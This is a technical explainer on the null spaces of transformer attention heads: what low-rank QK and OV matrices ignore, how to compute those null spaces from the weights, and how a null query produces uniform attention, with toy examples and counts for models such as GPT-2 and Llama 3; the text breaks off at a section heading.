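# Null spaces of attention heads: what low-rank QK and OV matrices ignore, and what that does to attention

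## How an attention head reads and writes through low-rank matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that use attention heads to move information from one position in a text to another. The network keeps one long vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Each head multiplies these vectors by matrices to get much shorter ones, which it works on. A matrix that turns long vectors into short ones must send many nonzero vectors to zero. The vectors it sends to zero make up its null space, which for a head of ordinary size covers most of the dimensions of the long vector. The part of a token's vector that lies in the null space has no effect on that head.

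### From the long vector to an attention weight

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which has a residual connection around every layer. The connection adds the layer's output to its input and passes on the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. For each token, the stream is a vector of length $d$ that starts as the token's embedding, the vector the network looks up for that token. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds to it.

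Write $x_i$ for the residual stream vector at position $i$. A head has three matrices with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, which turn $x_i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Queries and keys settle where the head looks. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{r}}$$

The divisor compensates for the fact that dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more components. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, $q \cdot k$ has variance $r$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the gradients in the next step too small to learn from.

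The softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, $A_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$, which are positive and sum to one. Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to the whole row multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so position $i$ attends only to itself and earlier positions.

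The head uses the attention weights to average the values, which contain the information it moves to position $i$. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns, turns the average back into a vector of length $d$, and the network adds that vector to the residual stream at position $i$.

### The merged form

Putting the definitions of query, key and value into these formulas makes all three disappear:

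$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{r}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

$W_O$ can move inside the sum because the attention weights are scalars. Two $d$ by $d$ matrices therefore describe the head. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, turns a pair of residual vectors into a score. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, turns an attended token's vector into what the head adds to the residual stream.

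Elhage and colleagues studied these two products, and there is good reason to prefer them to the keys and queries themselves. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $M$, replacing $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(M^{-1})^T W_K$ changes almost every query and key but leaves every score unchanged, because $M$ cancels in the product. A single number inside a key therefore means nothing on its own. The merged form also separates where a head attends from what it moves. If the attention weights are recorded on one run and held fixed on a second, the head's output on the second run is a linear function of the residual vectors, and $W_{OV}$ is the only weight matrix in that function.

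Elhage and colleagues claim little novelty for the mathematics. In the original description, a layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that the layer adds up the outputs of independent heads. *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) had already presented multi-head attention as such a sum. Elhage and colleagues' contribution was to use this form to reverse-engineer trained models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) continues this work by splitting the space shared by queries and keys into low-rank parts that a person can interpret.

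Running a model in merged form is inefficient because, with $d = 768$ and $r = 64$, $W_{QK}$ has 589,824 entries, while its two factors together have 98,304. The equations leave out biases and layer normalisation, the rescaling that most transformers apply to a residual vector before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues do the same because both can be folded into the weights, except for a scaling factor that differs from token to token.

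### Rank, null space and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point. A toy head with $d = 4$ and $r = 1$ makes this concrete. Let $W_Q = (1, 0, 2, 0)$ and $W_K = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. The score between a querying vector $x$ and an attended vector $y$ is then

$$(x_1 + 2x_3)(y_2 + y_3)$$

The fourth number of either vector does not affect the score. On the key side, raising $y_2$ and lowering $y_3$ by the same amount also leaves the score unchanged. The key-side null space is the set of all $y$ with $y_2 + y_3 = 0$, and the query-side null space is the set of all $x$ with $x_1 + 2x_3 = 0$. Both have three dimensions, but they differ, since $(2, 0, -1, 0)$ is in the query-side null space and not in the key-side one. $W_{QK}$ sends every vector in the key-side null space to zero, and its transpose does the same for the query-side null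 space. The value-side null space comes from the OV matrix and contains the vectors from which the head would move nothing even if it attended to them fully.

By the rank-nullity theorem, the rank of a matrix acting on $d$-dimensional vectors plus the dimension of its null space equals $d$. In the toy head, this is $1 + 3 = 4$.

We therefore need only a bound on the rank, which follows from the shapes of the matrices. The vector $W_K x_j$ has $r$ entries. Multiplying it by $W_Q^T$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, gives a sum of those columns weighted by the entries. The columns are the same for every $x_j$, so the outputs span at most $r$ dimensions. The same argument applies to $W_O W_V$, using the columns of $W_O$. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives this bound for the QK matrix. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) gives separate bounds for the QK and OV matrices, since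 queries and values can have different lengths.

Rank counts directions but does not measure how strongly a head responds to each. The singular value decomposition (SVD) does both. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots$, ordered by the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The $u$ vectors have length one and stand at right angles to one another, and so do the $v$ vectors. Applied to a head's score, the sum becomes

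$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}} \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

Each term multiplies the querying vector's component along one direction by the attended vector's component along another. The toy head has a single term, with $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{10}$. For the OV matrix, the head reads along $v_k$ and writes along $u_k$. The $v$ vectors with nonzero singular values span the read subspace on the value side, and the matching $u$ vectors span the write subspace.

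Any residual vector is the sum of a part in a matrix's read subspace and a perpendicular part in its null space. Real vectors seldom lie entirely in the null space, but the part that does never affects the matrix's output. Two vectors with the same part in the read subspace therefore produce the same output.

The rank of a head is a property of its weights, so it is the same for every input. The term "rank collapse" in the literature on transformers instead refers to the matrix of all the tokens' vectors, which depends on the input. In a stack of attention layers without residual connections, this matrix approaches rank one as depth grows, so the tokens become indistinguishable. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) explains that residual connections generally prevent this.

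### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has a residual stream of dimension $d = 768$ and twelve heads per layer with $r = 64$. The QK and OV matrices have rank at most 64, so each of a head's three null spaces has at least $768 - 64 = 704$ dimensions, about 92% of the total.

That percentage is the share of directions that a head ignores, not the share of information, because the residual stream may vary most along the 64 directions that remain. A layer as a whole can also read directions that one of its heads ignores. Twelve heads with 64 dimensions each make 768, so if their stacked key matrices have full rank, every direction affects the keys of at least one head.

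"Low rank" is also relative to $d$. An ordinary neuron reads one direction and writes one direction, so the researchers who built the visualisation tool HeadVis call heads "high rank" in the Transformer Circuits Thread, and give this as one reason heads are harder to display than neurons.

### Why heads are small

Vaswani and colleagues used several heads per layer so that the model could attend to different kinds of information at different positions at once, which a single head would average together. They divided the residual stream's length, $d = 512$, among eight heads, so each head has size $r = 512/8 = 64$. This keeps the total computation about the same as for one full-size head. For $n$ tokens and $h$ heads, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) estimates that each head needs on the order of $nd^2/h$ operations to compute its queries, keys and values, and $n^2d/h$ to compute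 attention. Multiplying by the number of heads cancels the division by $h$.

The experiments in the original paper only weakly support the choice. With computation held constant, one head of size 512 scored 24.9 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while eight heads of size 64 and sixteen of size 32 both scored 25.8. Thirty-two heads of size 16 scored 25.4. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar slow decline for BERT-large, an early language model with $d = 1024$. Going from 8 heads to 32 at a fixed parameter count lowered its F1 score on a question-answering test from 90.89 to 90.45. The paper attributes such losses to the rank limit, which restricts the attention patterns that one head can produce.

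Convention also seems to explain much of why heads have low rank. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, found that nearly every transformer sets the number of heads to $d/r$, with exceptions that differ by at most a factor of two. They knew of no theoretical or experimental grounds for preferring this rule to others. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, offers a reason for having many small heads. He argues that when a layer must store many relations between tokens in a vector too short to give each its own direction, the relations interfere. Spreading a fixed total of key dimensions over more heads reduces this interference, even if each token needs to attend to only one other. His proofs concern an idealised single layer, and his most realistic experiment trains one transformer block on frozen GPT-2 embeddings,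 so it is still unclear how far this explains the heads of large models.

The null spaces have been growing. Amsel and colleagues note that $r$ has mostly stayed between 64 and 128, while $d$ has grown from 512 in the original transformer to 8192 in LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. A null space takes up at least 87.5% of the dimensions when $d = 512$ and $r = 64$, and at least 98.4% when $d = 8192$ and $r = 128$.

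Even a head with random weights has null spaces of at least $d - r$ dimensions, and training cannot shrink them below that. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) likewise states that low-rank matrices can only access linear subspaces "by construction". A large null space is therefore no sign that a head failed to learn. Training determines which directions fall into the null space and how much the head uses the remaining $r$ dimensions.

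Elhage and colleagues see the low dimension of attention heads as part of what makes it possible to analyze a transformer in parts. Because each head works in so few dimensions, two heads can write to subspaces that don't overlap and have no effect on each other. A later head interacts with an earlier one only to the extent that it reads from the subspace the earlier one wrote to.

### Three meanings of "skipped"

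"The head skips this" can mean that a token gets little attention, that a token gets attention but adds nothing, or that information bypasses the head through the residual connection. The toy head can show all three at once. With $W_V = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and a $W_O$ that writes to the third slot, the head copies the first number of an attended token into the third slot of the current one. The text has three tokens, A, B and C, and C is the current one. C's query is $1 + 2 \cdot 0 = 1$.

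| Token | Residual vector | Score | Attention weight | Added to C's third slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.936 | 0 |
| B | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| C | (1, −1, 0, 6) | −1 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Token B gets under 5% of the attention because its score from the QK matrix is much lower than A's. It still supplies most of the output, because the softmax gives every unmasked token some weight and B's value is large. Token A gets almost all the attention but adds nothing to the output, because its vector lies in the value-side null space. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would wrongly conclude that A contributes more than B.

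After the head has acted, C's vector is $(1, -1, 0.25, 6)$. The head did not use the 6 in the fourth slot in any query, key or value, and the 6 is unchanged. The residual connection carries all of C's vector past the head, including the numbers the head read, but it is the only way forward for the fourth slot. Elhage and colleagues call this route the direct path when it runs through the entire model, from a token's embedding to the final prediction, without passing through any layer. Information in the residual stream stays there until a layer writes over it, so a direction that one head cannot read remains available to the other heads in its layer and to every later layer.

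## Computing a head's null spaces from its weights

Anyone who has a head's weights can compute its null spaces without running the model on any text. The computation starts with the normalisation before $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

### Folding in the normalisation

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components from each component, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each component by its own learned number, the gain. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *$W_K, W_V$ is Probably All You Need*, write it as

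$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the vector of gains, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the components of $x$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator above zero. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

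Apart from the denominator, all of this is linear and can move into the head's matrices. For the keys,

$$\tilde W_K = W_K\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,C, \qquad C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $C$ performs the mean subtraction. The same formula works for $W_Q$ and $W_V$, and for RMSNorm one leaves out $C$. The denominator is a positive number, so it cannot turn a zero key into a nonzero one, although a component in the null space can change the denominator and so rescale what the head does read. GPT-2 also adds a learned shift after the gain. The shift contributes the same constant to every key and doesn't alter the null space. On the query side, such a constant can keep a query away from zero.

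Skipping this step gives the wrong null space. Suppose $d = 2$, $r = 1$ and $W_K = (1, -1)$. The unfolded matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to zero. With gains of 1 and 2, the folded matrix is $(1, -2)$, which sends $(1, 1)$ to $-1$ and $(2, 1)$ to zero. In a model with LayerNorm, mean subtraction also removes any vector whose components are all equal, so the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ lies in all three null spaces of every head.

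From here on, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ stand for the folded matrices.

### Decomposing the factors

The next step is to take the SVD of each $r$ by $d$ matrix separately. For the keys this gives $W_K = U S V^T$, where $S$ holds the $r$ singular values. The columns of $V$ with nonzero singular values span the subspace that $W_K$ reads, and the null space of $W_K$ is everything perpendicular to that subspace.

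One could instead multiply out $W_{QK}$ and decompose the $d$ by $d$ result, but this is slower and less precise. The computation an SVD needs grows with the longer side of the matrix times the square of the shorter side, so for GPT-2 small, decomposing the full product takes $(768/64)^2 = 144$ times as much computation as decomposing one factor. The product also has 704 singular values that should be exactly zero, but floating-point error makes them tiny nonzero numbers, which are hard to tell apart from any small singular values the head really has.

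The factors alone do not give the singular values of $W_{QK}$, however. For these, use a QR decomposition, which writes a tall matrix as a matrix with perpendicular columns of length one times a small triangular matrix:

$$W_Q^T = B_Q T_Q, \qquad W_K^T = B_K T_K, \qquad W_{QK} = B_Q\,(T_Q T_K^T)\,B_K^T$$

The core $T_Q T_K^T$ is only $r$ by $r$. Because $B_Q$ and $B_K$ have orthonormal columns, the core has the same nonzero singular values as $W_{QK}$. If the core's SVD is $A \Sigma D^T$, the query-side singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ are the columns of $B_Q A$ and the key-side ones are the columns of $B_K D$. The same method works for the OV matrix, with $W_O$ in place of $W_Q^T$ and $W_V$ in place of $W_K$.

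The core also identifies vectors that the SVD of $W_K$ misses, those whose key is nonzero but perpendicular to every query the head can form. Their score is zero for every query. Such vectors exist only if $W_Q$ has rank below $r$. When the core has full rank, the key-side null space of $W_{QK}$ is exactly the null space of $W_K$.

In *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention*, McCormick multiplied the value and output matrices of each head in one layer of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model with $d = 7168$, and ran the SVD on the full 7,168 by 7,168 products. The product often had a lower effective rank (a count that disregards weak directions) than either of its factors, so it is worth examining too. The QR route finds the same nonzero singular values with less computation, from a 128 by 128 core.

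### Choosing a tolerance and building projectors

Rounding makes exact zeros rare, so the computation needs a tolerance below which a singular value counts as zero. The rank function in the Python library NumPy sets this tolerance by multiplying the largest singular value by the longer side of the matrix and by the machine epsilon, the relative gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic with $d = 768$, the tolerance is about 0.009% of the largest singular value.

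The weights should be in 32-bit or 64-bit form before this step. Many models store them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose machine epsilon is $1/128$. With that epsilon, the tolerance under NumPy's rule would be six times the largest singular value, so every singular value would count as zero. Rounding to bfloat16 also changes each weight by up to about 0.4%, so a singular value a few thousandths the size of the largest may come from rounding. The computed null space is strictly that of the stored weights.

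Let $V_K$ hold the key-side singular vectors above the tolerance. The projector onto the read subspace and the projector onto the null space are

$$P_K = V_K V_K^T, \qquad N_K = I - P_K$$

$P_K x$ is the part of a residual vector $x$ that affects the head's keys, and $N_K x$ is the rest. Computing $N_K x$ as $x - V_K (V_K^T x)$ is more efficient than storing $N_K$, which has $d^2$ entries. As a quick check, $W_K N_K$ should be zero up to rounding. The query and value sides each need their own projectors.

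### A head with three different null spaces

Take a head with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$, and write $e_1$ to $e_4$ for the four coordinate directions:

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Assume RMSNorm with gains of 1, so that folding changes nothing, and any $W_O$ of rank 2. The rows of $W_K$ are already perpendicular and of length one, so both its singular values are 1, $V_K$ has the columns $e_1$ and $e_3$, and $N_K$ keeps only the second and fourth components of a vector. The core of $W_{QK}$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix. For a querying vector $x$ and an attended vector $y$, the score is

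$$\frac{x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_3}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Direction | In the querying token | In the attended token's key | In the attended token's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | read | read | null |
| $e_2$ | read | null | null |
| $e_3$ | null | read | read |
| $e_4$ | null | null | read |

The head reads every direction in at least one of the three roles (query, key and value), but none in all three. The second slot affects the head only when its token is the query. If the fourth slot held a token's spelling, the spelling would never influence where the head attends, but the head would copy it from every token it did attend to. Because a head can ignore a direction such as $e_4$ in its attention pattern but not in its output, a claim that it ignores a direction needs to name the role.

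With LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm, the same weights would have different null spaces. Raising the third slot of $x$ by 1 raises the mean by $1/4$, so subtracting the mean lowers each of the first two slots by $1/4$. This changes the query, so $e_3$ is no longer in the query-side null space. That space still has two dimensions, but $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ now span it.

### Why single coordinates of a query mean nothing

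Replacing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M W_Q$ and $(M^{-1})^T W_K$, where $M$ is any invertible matrix, changes the basis inside the head but leaves every score unchanged. In the toy head, let $M = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}$ and take $x = (1, 2, 5, 0)$ and $y = (3, 7, 1, 4)$. The original query is $(1, 2)$ and the original key is $(3, 1)$, with a dot product of $3 + 2 = 5$. After the change, the query is $(3, 2)$ and the key is $(3, -2)$, and the dot product is $9 - 4 = 5$. The model behaves the same way with either version, so we can't determine from its behaviour which one it contains. The key's second coordinate changes sign with the basis, so its sign alone gives no information about the token.

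The change preserves the null spaces. An invertible $M$ sends only the zero vector to zero, so $M W_Q x$ is zero exactly when $W_Q x$ is. However, the separate singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can change. If $M$ is ten times the identity, all queries grow tenfold and all keys shrink tenfold. An $M$ that shrinks only one coordinate can make $W_Q$ look almost rank-deficient while $W_{QK}$ stays the same. The singular values of the core are therefore a more reliable measure of how strongly a head reads a direction.

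Karbevski and Mijoski describe the freedom to change a head's query and key weights without changing its attention scores as one invertible matrix per head. For a layer of GPT-2 small, that is $12 \times 64^2 = 49{,}152$ numbers, about 4% of the layer's query and key weights. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains that any query and key biases must change along with the weights. The value and output weights can be changed in the same way, to $M W_V$ and $W_O M^{-1}$, where $M$ is invertible. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that such changes can alter a ranking of heads by gradient size. Scaling a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor changes their gradients in opposite directions, although the model computes the same function.

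A change of basis inside a head cannot move its null spaces, but changing what the head reads from the residual stream can. Karbevski and Mijoski did this by training models the size of GPT-2 small with each layer's query matrix fixed to the identity. The first head's query was the first 64 components of the normalised vector, the second head's was the next 64, and so on. Throughout training, each head's queries therefore did not depend on the other 704 components of that vector. The model matched the standard model's validation loss of 2.944 with 8% fewer non-embedding parameters, though it needed a higher learning rate and a smaller attention scale. The comparison rests on single training runs at one scale, but it suggests that the rest of a small model can learn to put information in the components each head's queries use, so the position of the query-side null space matters less than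 one might expect.

### Rotary position embedding

GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where heads read it like anything else. Many newer models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which acts on the query and key after the head has computed them. It splits each into $r/2$ pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. In the score, the two rotations combine into a single rotation $R_\Delta$ that depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens:

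$$s = \frac{x^T W_Q^T R_\Delta W_K\, y}{\sqrt{r}}$$

Because a rotation is invertible, the rotated key is zero exactly when $W_K y = 0$. The same holds for queries, so the null spaces of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ don't depend on distance, and the procedure for computing them doesn't change.

The singular values and vectors of the full score matrix do depend on distance, since its core is now $T_Q R_\Delta T_K^T$. In the toy head, if two tokens are far enough apart for a rotation of 90 degrees, the score changes from $(x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_3)/\sqrt{2}$ to $(x_2 y_1 - x_1 y_3)/\sqrt{2}$. The directions are paired differently, but the head still reads only $e_1$ and $e_2$ from the querying token and $e_1$ and $e_3$ from the attended one. If the first rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ were twice as large, the core's singular values would also change, from 4 and 1 at distance zero to 2 and 2 at 90 degrees. Their product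 stays 4 because rotations have determinant 1. For the same reason, a core with full rank at one distance has full rank at every distance.

How much the score matrix changes with distance varies from head to head. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures it with

$$\rho = \text{average over } \Delta \text{ of } \frac{\lVert W_Q^T (R_\Delta - I) W_K \rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_Q^T W_K \rVert_F^2}$$

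where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and $\Delta$ runs through the powers of two up to the longest text the model accepts. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low $\rho$ tended to be induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and a score for this behaviour lay between $-0.55$ and $-0.74$. That makes sense for a head that matches content wherever it occurs, but the prediction is rough. In Mistral-7B, one has to search the lowest 30% of heads by $\rho$ to find the ten strongest induction heads.

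RoPE also removes most of the freedom to change basis. $M$ must leave the score unchanged at every distance, and Bento shows that this permits only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. A head with $r = 128$ therefore keeps 128 free numbers out of 16,384. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates weights to make them easier to store at low precision, does not rotate queries and keys because RoPE permits so few rotations. Each pair of numbers in a query has a fixed meaning under RoPE because it rotates with distance at its own rate, but the individual numbers within the pair still do not. Ordinary RoPE does not act on the values, so they keep the full freedom to change basis.

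### Null spaces shared by a whole layer

A direction has no effect on any of a layer's keys if it lies in the key-side null space of every head. These directions form the null space of the matrix made by stacking all the heads' key matrices vertically. If the layer has $h$ separate key matrices, the stacked matrix has $hr$ rows, so its null space has at least $d - hr$ dimensions.

For GPT-2 small, $hr = d$, so this lower bound is zero. A square matrix with random entries is invertible with probability one, so the unfolded stack should have no null space. Folding in LayerNorm adds exactly one direction to the null space, $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which also has no effect on the layer's queries and values.

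Most large models now have far bigger shared null spaces, because their heads share keys and values to save memory. A model generating text must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store (the KV cache) can take more memory than the weights. In grouped-query attention, several heads have different query matrices but share one key matrix and one value matrix. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, call such sharing standard in large-scale models. Heads in the same group have identical key-side null spaces, and any change of basis must apply to the whole group.

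*Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank for a layer's keys as the number of key heads times their size. Meta's Llama 3 8B has $d = 4096$ and 32 query heads, but only 8 key heads of size 128, so the keys in each layer read at most 1,024 dimensions and miss at least 3,072. According to *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Google's Gemma 3 4B has $d = 2560$ and 4 key heads of size 256. Its keys therefore miss at least 1,536 dimensions.

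The key matrices in a Llama layer together read at most 1,024 dimensions, and the value matrices read at most another 1,024. At least 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions are therefore null for both. The query matrices can read all 4,096, since $32 \times 128 = 4096$. Information in those null dimensions can affect where a token attends, but the layer's attention can't move it to other tokens.

Latent attention goes further by compressing each token's vector into two shorter latent vectors, one from which all the heads compute their keys and values and another for their queries. McCormick gives the sizes for DeepSeek-V3 as 512 for keys and values and 1,536 for queries, against $d = 7168$. His figures leave out a rotary key of 64 numbers that all heads share. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) describes how designs of this type compute this key directly from the layer's input. The keys of a layer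 therefore depend on at most $512 + 64 = 576$ dimensions of that input, and at least 6,592 do not affect them. Queries, keys and values together depend on at most $512 + 64 + 1536 = 2112$ dimensions, so the entire attention layer ignores at least 5,056. Llama 3 8B has no such ignored dimensions if its stacked query matrix has full rank.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives evidence on whether reading so few dimensions hurts performance. Latent attention with 576 cached numbers per token at first did worse than grouped-query attention with 2,048. It scored 48.9 against 53.3 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 33.5 against 38.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. The team then changed the optimiser to update each head's matrices separately, and the scores rose to 51.8 and 36.7. About two thirds of the gap came from the training method, so the narrower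 read subspace can explain at most the rest.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a design in which the count is less direct. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro merge the entries of many consecutive tokens into a single entry of 512 numbers, which serves all heads as both key and value. A token affects the merged entry through two matrices, each of which depends on at most 512 dimensions of the input. One computes the token's own 512 numbers, and the other determines how heavily each of them counts in the merger. Because the merging weights pass through a softmax, no single key matrix exists, but a direction that both matrices send to zero still leaves the entry unchanged. With $d = 7168$, these directions form a space of at least 6,144 dimensions. Other layers use four matrices, which leaves at least 5,120. Both counts omit a separate branch that gives each query direct access to the most recent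 tokens, and the second also omits a component that selects which entries a query may attend to.

| Model | $d$ | Dimensions the layer's keys read, at most | Shared key-side null space, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 767 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 1,024 | 1,536 (60%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 1,024 | 3,072 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 576 | 6,592 (92%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, layers with two matrices, merged entries only | 7,168 | 1,024 | 6,144 (86%) |

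For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $d$ is the length of the vector that enters a layer. The residual stream is several times larger because the model keeps several parallel streams of length $d$ for every token. Before each layer, the model adds these streams up with weights that depend partly on the token, and the null spaces in the table apply to that weighted sum. Differences between the streams that cancel in the sum also do not reach the layer, but which differences cancel varies from token to token, so they cannot be determined from the attention weights alone.

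## Queries in the null space: when attention becomes uniform

If a token's residual vector lies in the null space of $W_Q$, the head's query for that token is zero. The dot product of zero with any key is zero, so all the scores are equal and the softmax divides the attention evenly. Under a causal mask, position $i$ sees $i$ tokens, so

$$W_Q x_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s_{ij} = 0 \text{ for all } j \le i \;\Rightarrow\; A_{ij} = \frac{e^0}{i\,e^0} = \frac{1}{i}$$

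Some layers use a sliding window, which limits each token's attention to the most recent $w$ tokens. In these layers, a query in the null space gives each token it can attend to a weight of $1/\min(i, w)$, where $i$ is the query's position in the sequence, counting from 1.

A head with a null query still writes to the residual stream. Its attention weights are uniform and sum to one, so it adds the average OV output of the visible tokens, $\frac{1}{i}\sum_j W_{OV}\,x_j$.

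The toy head with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$ shows this. Its queries depend on the first two slots of a vector, its keys on the first and third, and its values on the third and fourth. In the text below, D is the current token and lies along $e_3$. All four vectors have a root mean square of 1, so RMSNorm leaves them unchanged.

| Token | Residual vector | Key | Value | Score from D | Attention weight |
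|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |

D's query is $(0, 0)$, and the average value is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Half of that average comes from D's own third slot, which affects D's value but not its query.

### The exact condition

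A zero query is enough for uniform attention, but it isn't necessary. The weights are equal exactly when the scores are equal, so the condition on the query $q$ is

$$q \cdot (k_j - k_m) = 0 \quad \text{for all visible } j, m$$

Attention is uniform only if the query has the same dot product with every key, which means the query is orthogonal to every difference between keys. The shared dot product can be large.

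Suppose $n$ keys are in general position, meaning that they satisfy no special linear relations. Their differences then span $\min(n-1, r)$ dimensions, and the queries that attend uniformly form a subspace of dimension $r - \min(n-1, r)$. In a head with $r = 64$, the tenth token attends to ten keys. Their differences span 9 dimensions, which leaves a 55-dimensional space of queries with uniform attention. At the 64th token this space has one dimension, and from the 65th token on, only the zero query attends uniformly. Even at the tenth token, a randomly drawn query has zero probability of lying in the 55-dimensional space, so training would have to put it there.

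In the toy head, if A and D were the only tokens, the query $(1, 1)$ would attend to both equally, because it is orthogonal to the difference of their keys, $(2, -2)$. With B added, attention is no longer uniform, because B's score is 0 and the other two are $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

The keys of a trained head need not be in general position. If they all have the same component along some direction, a query along that direction attends uniformly, however long the text is. A key bias, a learned vector that some models add to every key, creates such a shared component. The bias cancels in the difference between any two keys, so it has no effect on attention. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) proved this in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, then replaced the key biases of RoBERTa-large, an early language model, with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on three text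 classification tasks stayed the same to all four reported decimal places. Their proof doesn't apply to models with RoPE, which rotates the bias by a different angle at every position, so it no longer cancels.

### How close to zero is close enough

Real queries are seldom exactly zero. Call the gap between the highest and lowest score in a row the spread, $\delta$. No term in the softmax can exceed another by more than a factor of $e^\delta$, which gives

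$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le A_{ij} \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this bound and also limit the spread by the size of the weights and inputs. In terms of queries and keys, the limit is

$$\delta \le \frac{\lVert q \rVert \, \max_{j,m} \lVert k_j - k_m \rVert}{\sqrt{r}}$$

If $r = 64$ and keys have length 8, which is typical when their components have variance 1, two keys differ by at most 16. A query of length 0.1 then has a spread of at most $0.1 \times 16 / 8 = 0.2$. With 100 visible tokens, every weight lies between 0.0082 and 0.0122, close to the uniform 0.01. A query of length 8 allows a spread of up to 16, so the bound barely constrains the weights.

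The length of a query thus controls how selective the head is, separately from the query's direction. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) compare this length to an inverse temperature in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*. Lengthening a query multiplies all the score differences in its row, which sharpens the attention unless the scores were equal. A null query corresponds to the limit of infinite temperature.

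### What breaks the result

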